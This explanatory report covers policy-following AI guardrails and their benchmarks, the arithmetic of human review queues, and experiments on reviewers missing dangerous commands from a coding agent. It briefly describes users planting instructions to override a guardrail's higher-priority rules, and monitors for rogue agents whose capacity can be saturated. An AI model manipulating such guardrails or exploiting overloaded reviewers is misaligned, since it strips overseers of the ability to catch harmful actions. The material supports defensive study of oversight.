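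GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised image guardrail, had an F1 of 59.2% but a Policy Shift Score of only 3.2%. The general model GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1 (57.8%) but a far higher Policy Shift Score (45.5%). Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best among the existing models, with an F1 of 70.6% and a Policy Shift Score of 50.6%, which means it got both answers right only about half the time. People who answered the questions without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, which suggests that some labels are debatable.

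### Many policies at once

A service often has to check each item against several policies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company gave a model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every one. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard (120b) scored 46.3%, and the smaller version (20b) scored 43.6%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and gpt-5-thinking, a general model, scored 43.2%. The models that OpenAI adapted to make gpt-oss-safeguard scored only about 32%, so the extra training in following policies evidently helped.

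A score of 46% sounds as if the guardrail is wrong more often than it is right, but the scoring rule is severe. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on each of 15 policies, and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right on all 15 is

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

This is only an illustration. OpenAI's report does not state how many policies the test used, so the match with its result means nothing. With 5 policies, a score of 46.3% would imply an accuracy of about 86% on each, and with 30 policies about 97%. The errors are also probably not independent, because an ambiguous post is likely to cause errors under several policies at once. In that case, the accuracy on each policy would be lower than these estimates.

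OpenAI gives two limits of the method. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy text, so a company with one complex and stable policy may be better off training a classifier. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases it also runs the Safety Reasoner in the background, so users do not have to wait, and intervenes if the Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe.

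Violations that the small classifiers miss never reach the larger model. If they pass on 95% of violations and the larger model catches 90% of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The small classifiers also partly bring back the old problem, because their training fixed which subjects they treat as risky. They would probably pass on a threat of violence but might well miss the summary of staff absences in the previous section, which looks harmless and breaks a rule only because an analyst is reading it. A new policy on an unusual subject may therefore need its own screening classifier, or the larger model may have to check everything.

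### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

Real policies contain rules that modify other rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, which average between five and seven.

At level 0, each rule stands alone. Level 1 adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditional rules, which can forbid something otherwise acceptable. In one conversation, for example, the user asks about including location data in a research project, which triggers a requirement for written consent. Level 2 expresses the policy in a framework of fictional concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it has learned about categories such as fraud or privacy.

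| Share of conversations with exactly the right list | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| *Average number of rules in the policy* | *16.1* | *28.7* | *33.0* |

GPT-5.5 scored best overall when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit, although Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly more lists exactly right at levels 0 and 2. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the test.

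If errors were independent, the calculation used for 15 policies would put GPT-5.5's accuracy per rule at about 96% at level 0, 96% at level 1 and 94% at level 2. Most of the drop in its score from 54% to 35% could come from having more rules to get right. Only the unfamiliar framework seems to make each judgment noticeably harder. The safeguard model's accuracy per rule, however, would fall from 94% to 87% between levels 0 and 1, so it appears to have trouble combining rules in a long policy.

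The model's level 1 score rises from 2% to 42% when it judges one rule at a time and receives the relevant parts of the policy with each rule. This takes about 29 judgments per conversation instead of one, and someone has to work out beforehand which rules affect which. It may be worth the effort for an organisation with a few important policies.

Many mistakes at level 0 came from matching keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim when it had only attributed the claim to someone else or had denied it. At level 1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed other details showing that the exception did not apply.

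The labels may also contain errors. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels, and human experts who checked a sample agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. Even a few errors would greatly lower exact-match scores. If one label in 50 were wrong, a perfect guardrail would produce the expected list only about half the time at level 2, since 0.98^33 is 0.51.

### Falling back on learned ideas of safety

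Low scores do not show why a model fails. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested more directly whether models apply the policy they are given. They took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict, which should now have been "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to accept customers' own policies, correctly changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned step by step. Part of that advantage may be because Qwen3-4B missed most violations in the first place, and a model that tends to answer "safe" will often be right once the rule is gone.

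When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, however, all three models mostly answered "safe". DynaGuard therefore seems to respond more to the presence of a list of rules than to the content of the particular rule. It is also affected by the order of the rules, which should not matter. On a second test set, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers rearranged them.

PolicyShiftBench points to the same failure. Models learn in training what unsafe content usually looks like, and many rely on that when the supplied policy differs. They can then flag content the policy allows or miss content it prohibits. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the general model Qwen3-VL-8B on content that is normally acceptable but that a newly added rule prohibited, and the model caught only 38% of it.

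An organisation is more likely to notice when a guardrail blocks content its policy allows than when it lets through content the policy forbids. Medical students will complain if a guardrail keeps blocking their anatomy pictures. But if a company forbids its assistant to mention an unannounced product and the guardrail lets most mentions through, the company may not find out until the news has leaked.

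Specialised safety training can make a model harder to adapt to a new policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard 4, Meta's guardrail, in place of its built-in categories. Llama Guard's F1 on a random sample of posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24, but Llama 4, the general model it is based on, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Even Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, although human annotators had judged only 2.7% unsafe. A company choosing a guardrail should probably test an ordinary general model alongside the specialised ones.

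### Training on contradictory policies

One remedy is to train a model on examples that it cannot get right without using the policy. *CoPE* (2025), by Samidh Chakrabarti, David Willner and colleagues, describes this approach for a content-labelling model from the company Zentropi. The training data pairs the same content with contradictory policies, so a post can be a violation in one example and acceptable in another. A model that has only memorised which posts are bad will get half of these examples wrong. The developers reported that, across seven kinds of harm, CoPE, with 9 billion parameters, was at least as accurate as frontier models about a hundred times its size.

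Song and colleagues applied a similar idea to images. They trained their model, PolicyShiftGuard, with a penalty that applied unless an image's "unsafe" score was clearly higher under the policy that blocks the image than under the policy that permits it. The 7-billion-parameter version achieved a Policy Shift Score of 72.1%, compared with 4.8% for the model they started from. When they removed the penalty but kept the extra data, F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, so the direct comparison of policies seems to matter more than the amount of data. The model was still more accurate on the family of policies used in training (86.3%) than on policy definitions it had not seen (69.9%).

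Bai and colleagues at Ant Group edited the rules in their training examples, adding exemptions or widening or narrowing a rule's scope, and recalculated the correct label after each edit. They also trained SingGuard to go through the policy rule by rule before deciding. The table gives its accuracy on content whose status changes under a new policy and on content whose status stays the same.

| Status of the content | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, full reasoning |
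|---|---:|---:|
| Normally unsafe, still prohibited | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Normally safe, still allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Normally unsafe, now allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Normally safe, now prohibited | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

All of the improvement comes from catching more violations. SingGuard is slightly worse than the general model at letting through content that the policy allows, so on this evidence it would not help an organisation whose main problem is over-blocking. It also misses 43% of newly prohibited content, which is a lot if the new rule is important.

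Going through every rule is slow. SingGuard took 7.3 seconds per item with full reasoning and 0.4 seconds for a direct answer. In a hybrid mode, it answers directly when its confidence is high and reasons only about the rest. This mode averaged 0.7 seconds per item and was nearly as accurate as full reasoning, at 73.8%. The method depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated, and Bai and colleagues warn that calibration may be poor on content that differs from the training data.

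Li and colleagues' Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) saves time in a different way, by doing most of its reasoning in ten internal vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written text. It then gives a verdict and identifies any broken rules by number. It took about 0.75 seconds per item, against 8.4 seconds for a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning. Its average accuracy over two test sets was 84.5%, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Nearly all of that lead comes from one set, and LPG had trained on other examples from the same source. On the second set, where the researchers had rearranged the rules and added cases with the violated rule removed, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%. This is a respectable result for a model half the size of DynaGuard-8B, but it is weak evidence that LPG follows the supplied policy more faithfully.

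The guardrails described above all judge content produced by a person or another system. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), an earlier proposal by Jingyu Zhang, Ahmed Elgohary and colleagues, instead trains the answering model itself to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what is allowed, which an authorised customer can add to the model's instructions. The model can then fit its reply to the policy from the start, whereas a guardrail can only release or block what the model has already written. But the same model interprets the policy and writes the reply, so if it misinterprets the config, no second check stops the reply. The customer would probably still want a separate guardrail.

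### Instructions or examples: a test on Bluesky

Researchers or AI models wrote many of the policies in these tests specifically for testing. Majumdar and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, used a policy that a platform applies. They collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky, labelled them by hand and asked general models to judge them in two tests. In one, the models received instructions in the form of the written policy. In the other, they received examples, consisting of ten earlier moderation decisions for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

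On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Instructions required much less processing, because each example adds text and often images. Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, got through more than six times as many posts with instructions as with examples.

Models given only the names and short definitions of the categories flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged, so general models do use the policy text to some extent, even if they do not follow it reliably.

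The comparison with Bluesky has several limitations. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points, and a difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is not meaningful. Bluesky's system caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, but everything it flagged in this sample was a real violation. Bluesky may have chosen a high threshold because it considers a wrong label worse than a missed one, and F1 does not reflect that preference. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers substituted those of Hive, the company whose software automates some of the labels. They also judged the posts themselves instead of asking professional moderators.

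### Unclear policies and live traffic

In all these tests, the correct answers come from the policy or from someone's interpretation of it, so a high score does not mean the policy is right. A guardrail that perfectly applied the bank's ban on investment topics would still refuse to explain what a bond is. OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through the model to find definitions that are too broad. This may expose unclear wording, but staff still have to decide what the policy should allow.

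Test designers also remove much of the ambiguity that real policies contain. Zhang and colleagues discarded cases in which their reviewers found a rule or conversation ambiguous, but an organisation cannot discard its difficult cases. When Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, gave different decisions on Bluesky posts, two members of Majumdar's team separately judged which decision was better. Their agreement was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

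The mix of content in live traffic also affects the results. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% were unsafe, and 88% of the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged were real violations. In the random sample, with the same model and policy, that share fell to 55%. SafePyramid is even further from ordinary traffic, because its average conversation breaks at least five rules.

Some users will also try to manipulate the guardrail by putting instructions in the item it judges. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the model print a phrase that a higher-priority message had forbidden. The 120b version of gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 73% of the time and the 20b version 51%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, so these figures do not measure how often a user could obtain a false verdict. But they suggest that an organisation should try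 such attacks on its own guardrail before relying on it.

An overall accuracy figure does not show whom the errors affect. A guardrail that is right 95% of the time might make scattered mistakes that affect everyone a little, or it might misapply one exception every time, so that a clinic's patients can never send a photograph of a surgical scar. The clinic would need to examine its own traffic, separately for each kind of request, to find out which is happening.

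## Calculation: why review capacity falls behind

Many organisations rely on human reviewers to correct what a guardrail gets wrong. Whether they have enough reviewers is partly a matter of arithmetic. The workload in a given period is

hours of review = decisions × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60,

and reviewers can keep up only if they have at least that many hours.

Suppose a company's AI systems make 100,000 decisions a week, and each one takes three minutes to review. Reviewing all of them would take 5,000 hours. If each reviewer has 30 hours a week left after meetings, training and breaks, the company needs 167 reviewers. If it reviews only 5% of decisions, it needs 250 hours, or nine reviewers.

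The minutes per review are easy to underestimate because judging the output is only part of the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) divides a review into three tasks: working out what kind of statement the output makes, judging it, and responding, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection.

Missed errors also create work later. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) simulate a task that takes an hour by hand. With AI assistance, a reviewer spends 30 minutes checking a draft but misses an error in 15% of drafts, and correcting it later takes well over two hours on average. Each task therefore takes an average of 51 minutes with AI. A company that recorded only the checking time would think it had halved the work, when it had saved 15%.

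A saving of that size may not be enough for an overloaded team. With 40 hours and 44 such tasks a week, the team can keep up only if it uses AI for at least 61% of them. With 48 tasks, it will fall behind even if it uses AI for all of them.

### Most of the work comes from false alarms

Suppose the company uses a guardrail to decide which of the 100,000 decisions a person sees. Of the 100,000, 100 are harmful (a base rate of 0.1%), and the guardrail catches 90 of those (90% recall). The table compares two false positive rates.

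| | 5% false positive rate | 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful decisions flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Acceptable decisions flagged | 4,995 | 500 |
| All flags | 5,085 | 590 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Review time at three minutes each | 254 hours | 29.5 hours |
| Review time per harmful decision flagged | 2.8 hours | 20 minutes |

Even with a precision of 1.8%, the guardrail cuts the reading time needed to find each harmful decision from 50 hours to 2.8. But reviewers still spend 250 of the 254 hours on acceptable decisions. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only ten flags and half an hour of work, so the size of the queue depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

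As the first section showed, precision falls with the base rate, so it can be much higher in a test with many harmful cases than where such cases are rare. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue AI agents, has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, close to the rates of the first guardrail in the table. Its precision is about 60% at the test's base rate of 8.1%, but would be 1.7% if the base rate were 0.1%.

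*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour in advance, also calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. It sets a lenient standard of at least 75% recall and 70% precision, and none of the models it tested met both. To meet that standard with 75% recall, a monitor would need a false positive rate of at most about 2.8% at this base rate, and at most about 0.03% at a base rate of 0.1%. A company that expects harmful decisions to be rare should therefore ask a supplier about false positives first.

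### A queue needs spare capacity

The better guardrail produces 29.5 hours of work a week, and one reviewer has 30 hours. Whether that is enough also depends on when the cases arrive.

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates in cases per hour. A reviewer who needs three minutes per case has a capacity of 20 an hour.

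| Arrivals per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time to completion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

When the number of cases rises from 16 to 19 an hour, the average time quadruples. Cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer who has nothing to do for ten minutes cannot save that time for a busy period.

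The company's 590 flags over 30 hours average about 19.7 an hour. At that rate, the average case would take about three working hours to complete with one reviewer and about four minutes with two. Each of the two reviewers would be busy less than half the time, which a manager might well mistake for overstaffing.

The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate. Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. One reviewer takes cases in order, nobody withdraws a case, and the results are long-run averages. Real workloads often violate the first assumption, because cases come in bursts around deadlines, product launches or news events. If 20 extra cases arrive at once, a reviewer who receives 16 cases an hour and has spare capacity for four more needs about five hours to clear them. A reviewer who receives 19 an hour has spare capacity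 for only one more and needs about 20 hours.

Variation in the length of reviews has a similar effect. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time,

where ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. In the simple model c² is 1, and at 19 arrivals an hour the wait is 57 minutes. If every review took exactly three minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve. If a few very long cases raised c² to 4, the wait would be over two hours, although the average review still took three minutes. Bursts can be approximated by replacing the 1 in the formula with the same measure of variation for the gaps between arrivals.

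AI assistance can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, occasional long corrections make task times much more variable with AI than with manual work. When 0.6 tasks arrive an hour, their formula gives an average wait of 50 minutes for manual work and 60 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is close to overload, so the shorter average task matters more and AI reduces the wait from about five hours to three.

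### Deadlines and unreliable models

When an agent has to wait for approval, a long delay can make review impossible. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs a person's approval for orders of €50,000 or more, where the system rejects an order if nobody responds within ten minutes. In the simple queue, if all orders stayed in it, about half would miss that deadline at 16 arrivals an hour, and 85% at 19. Approving orders by default would avoid the delay, but orders would then go through without human review whenever the reviewers were busy. Lowering the limit to €30,000 would send more orders to the same reviewers and make every order wait longer, so a company has to choose the limit and the number of reviewers together.

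Demand for review can also rise suddenly because the model has become less reliable, for example when criminals invent a type of fraud it was not trained to recognise. If escalations rise from 16 an hour to 20, a manageable queue becomes one that never clears. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, calculate that an organisation should escalate more cases while the model is unreliable and let the queue grow for a time, but become more selective as the backlog lengthens. When the arrival rate and the unreliability are both high enough, no rule can maintain the safety standard and keep the queue finite. They assume that the organisation knows when reliability has fallen. In practice it may find out only after the harm has occurred, so its queue could look normal when it should be escalating more.

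### Compound load against linear capacity

So far the number of decisions has been constant on average, but Naito considers what happens when it grows. He defines the load as V × L, where V is the number of items for review and L is the time each one needs. Review can be thorough only while V × L is no greater than C, the reviewer time available.

If load grows at a compound rate g and capacity increases by a fixed amount each year, then after t years

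load = W₀(1 + g)^t and capacity = C₀(1 + at),

where W₀ and C₀ are the starting levels and a is the yearly increase as a share of C₀. Naito's Proposition 1 states that load will exceed capacity in finite time, however much spare capacity there is at the start. If s is the initial ratio of capacity to load, the crossing comes at the time t that satisfies

t = [ln(s) + ln(1 + at)] ÷ ln(1 + g).

Spare capacity and hiring appear only inside logarithms, which grow slowly. The growth rate of the load is in the denominator, so reducing it has a much larger effect. The table applies the formula to an organisation that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds 10% of its starting capacity each year.

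| Change | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---:|
| None (load grows 30% a year) | 3.9 |
| Double the capacity | 7.4 |
| Double it again | 10.7 |
| Keep the original capacity, but halve load growth to 15% | 9.9 |

Doubling the number of reviewers a second time requires twice as many new reviewers as the first doubling and gains slightly less time. Tools that speed up reviewers by a fixed factor have the same effect as extra staff. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays constant, even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays the point at which it exceeds capacity by only 11.4 years.

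The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, but it is useful for checking a staffing plan. An organisation that promises to "hire more reviewers" should be able to say how fast it expects the review load to grow and in what year the new staff will no longer be enough.

### Limits on submissions

Naito's proposal is for fields where anyone can submit material and mistakes can do serious harm, such as patents, court filings and academic peer review. He wants institutions to control how much material enters review without judging its content first. If people judged it, they would use up the time he is trying to protect, and if AI judged it, someone would have to check the AI.

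The first measure is a limit on how many items each person may submit in a period, with identity checks to stop people opening extra accounts. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month. Applicants could respond with longer submissions, so Naito adds a score based on features that software can count. For a patent application, these might be the number of claims, the length and the number of references, each divided by the median for past applications. Values below one count as one, and the score is the product of these values (institutions could also weight the features). An application with twice the usual claims, three times the usual length and half the usual references would score 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

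The institution also caps the time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. A submission with a high score, or one beyond the person's allowance, has to meet an extra requirement before it joins the queue. Naito's example is waiting in an office for two hours or more under a verified identity. He offers this only to show that his conditions can be met together. He does not recommend it, partly because it would burden disabled applicants and people who live far away.

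In Naito's 100,000 simulations, load exceeded capacity after a median of five years with extra supervision alone and eight years with the package. The package lost this advantage in most simulations if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, which seems quite likely given that AI is good at rewriting documents to fit constraints. The simple limit on submissions looks more durable, because it kept load within capacity for all 30 simulated years when the work per item did not grow. All these results depend on growth rates and effects that Naito assumed, so they are not forecasts.

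The cap protects reviewers from overload but does not remove the excess demand. If demand keeps compounding, the institution must admit a shrinking share of it or let the backlog grow without limit. In the median simulation, half of all demand was beyond capacity by the tenth year, even with the full package. The main benefit is that applicants and the public can see the rationing and argue about it.

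A company that runs its own agents can slow them down, narrow their permissions or run fewer of them, so it does not need identity checks or waiting rooms. Naito accepts that ordinary staffing may keep pace where an institution controls its own volume, as a hospital does when it uses AI to help diagnose its patients.

### Can capacity compound as well?

Proposition 1 assumes that institutions' review capacity grows linearly. A patent office that charges a fee for every application could hire in proportion to its workload, if it could find enough qualified people. AI might also keep making reviewers faster. Naito covers the case where capacity compounds too, in which load overtakes capacity only if load grows faster. If capacity starts at twice what is needed and load grows by 30% a year, load overtakes capacity after 2.6 years if capacity is constant and after 8.7 years if capacity grows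 by 20% a year. If both grow by 30%, load never overtakes capacity.

Reviewers probably could not keep up for long by reading faster. If volume grew 30% a year for ten years and staffing stayed the same, a three-minute review would have to shrink to about 13 seconds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying it is tied to human time. The paper also warns that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots.

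Reducing the number of cases is more promising. In the earlier example, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% removes 88% of the workload. With 30% annual growth and constant capacity, this delays the shortfall by about eight years, compared with 2.6 years for doubling the staff. The number of flags will then grow again from the lower level, but the reduction might be enough if the growth in decisions also slows. An insurer's claims, for instance, depend on how many customers it has, and 30% growth is unlikely to last for decades.

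Not every decision needs review, so an organisation could hold its review workload constant by reviewing a smaller share each year. At 30% annual growth, a share of 5% would fall to about 0.4% after ten years. This may be reasonable for password resets, where staff can reverse an error. For serious harms, the number of errors matters as well as the rate. In Naito's example, a regulator that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate ends up with 50% more harmful approvals.

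These objections weaken the claim that review must fail everywhere, but the claim remains fairly strong where the volume of cases has no fixed limit, the harm is serious and a person has to examine each case. Elsewhere, whether review keeps up depends on the organisation's choices, especially about what it sends to reviewers.

### Shorter reviews instead of longer queues

The calculations above assume that every review takes as long as it should, but reviewers can speed up. A team with 100 hours for the 5,085 flags in the first example could avoid a backlog by spending 71 seconds on each. The next section covers experiments on how reviewers' attention declines.

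Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to minimise total losses will check fewer drafts when the queue is congested, because time spent on one draft delays every other case. Checking less therefore need not be a sign of laziness. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue. The reviewer's best response is to raise the level of risk that triggers a check from about 11% to 33%, so drafts with a one-in-four chance of containing an error go through unread.

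Their model also assumes that each extra minute of review catches a fixed proportion of the remaining errors. Suppose that three minutes of review catches 90% of the harmful decisions a reviewer sees. With 71 seconds per flag, reviewers would catch about 60%, or 54 of the 90 harmful decisions that the guardrail flagged. A less sensitive guardrail, with 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would flag 1,069 decisions, only 70 of them harmful. Reviewers could spend three minutes on each flag and stop 63 harmful decisions. The less sensitive guardrail would therefore prevent more harm, and reviewing its flags would take only 53 of the 100 hours.

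*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off for software agents by varying the escalation threshold and the reviewer's capacity, using 125 actions such as installing a package or deleting files. It does not study real reviewers, so it cannot show how quickly their accuracy falls under load.

An organisation that monitors only its queue could miss the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be present long before a failure reveals it. Naito suggests comparing reviewers' daily workload with their rate of missed errors and later reversals, and setting the cap below the point where errors begin to rise. He would also occasionally insert known errors into the queue, because measuring speed alone would favour a team that approves everything in 71 seconds.

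## Experiments: what human reviewers catch and miss

The last calculation in the previous section assumed that a reviewer with three minutes per case stops 90% of harmful decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study in which people stopped a dangerous command from a coding agent 13.6% of the time.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

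The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the setting in which Claude Code uses an automated reviewer (described in a later section). Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed 6 that the testers blocked. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
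|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. These testers would have added about half a percentage point to the rate auto mode achieved alone.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%), so the commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people too. This result gives little support to one argument for a second reviewer, that it may notice different things.

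### How much the study can show

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The study's design raises more serious doubts. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. But they also knew they were being observed, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, so it is unclear how many would normally approve such commands in their jobs.

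Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the study. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, and some of the 143 testers may have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger. Anthropic also sells the product, and published the result when announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its plans. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

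Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start. This could account for part of the fall if the vendor did not choose the command's position at random, and Anthropic does not say whether it did.

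A replication would need researchers with no stake in the product and, as participants, developers working on code they care about. The researchers should place the dangerous commands at random, include harmless commands that look alarming, and publish the full list of commands. Each participant should get several dangerous commands, some much less obvious than others, but not so many that people start to expect them. The study could use fewer than 1,053 people, since about 100 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%.

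Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This may be consistent with its results, because someone checking one important change has a reason to look closely that a tester answering their fiftieth routine prompt lacks.

Reviewers may miss an error because errors are rare, because they trust the machine, or because they lack the time or information to judge. More than one of these probably affected Anthropic's testers, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Other experiments have varied them separately.

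### When errors are rare

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers notice hazards less often when hazards are rare.

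Some of the effect could come from reviewers reasonably taking the odds into account. Suppose a suspicious feature, such as deleting files outside the project folder, is ten times as common in dangerous commands as in safe ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with this feature has a 10/11 (91%) chance of being dangerous. If only 1% are dangerous, the odds are 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. A reviewer who blocks commands that are more likely to be dangerous than safe will block this one in the first case and approve it in the second, while being equally attentive in both. By the threshold formula in the section on policies, approving it is still a mistake if a wrong approval is more than about ten times as bad as a wrong block.

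Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's thoughts drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause of misses, which is that people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they give that answer too quickly. If Dewis and colleagues are right, breaks and shorter shifts should help more than telling reviewers how serious a miss would be.

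The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved the detection of rare targets. In that one, searchers had occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. The failure of slower responses suggests that organisations may not solve the problem by setting a minimum review time.

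*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets, although rarity mattered more than reward. Planted test items, which a later section covers as a routine check, have had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents them as a remedy, but in breast screening they did no better than having two people read each scan.

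The rarity of errors probably matters when people review AI decisions too, but the percentages from image searches may not carry over. A person searching an image for a knife knows what a knife looks like, whereas a reviewer of AI decisions may have to work out what would count as an error.

### Trust in the machine

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's recommendation too readily, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as when an adviser approves an unsuitable draft. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an adviser never opens a draft that the guardrail did not flag.

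*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. It found that automation bias depends on factors including professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard the output is to verify. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often failed to improve decisions, and could strengthen misplaced trust among less experienced professionals. Making more effort to verify reduced complacency. Romeo and Conti searched for studies that used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", so their review is better evidence of what influences the bias than of how common it is.

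The choice of participants makes a large difference. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies examined found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the outcome. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. In the remaining studies, experts on realistic tasks also showed much weaker bias. This gives good reason to suspect that Anthropic's paid testers did worse than developers would on their own code.

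Automated advice can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

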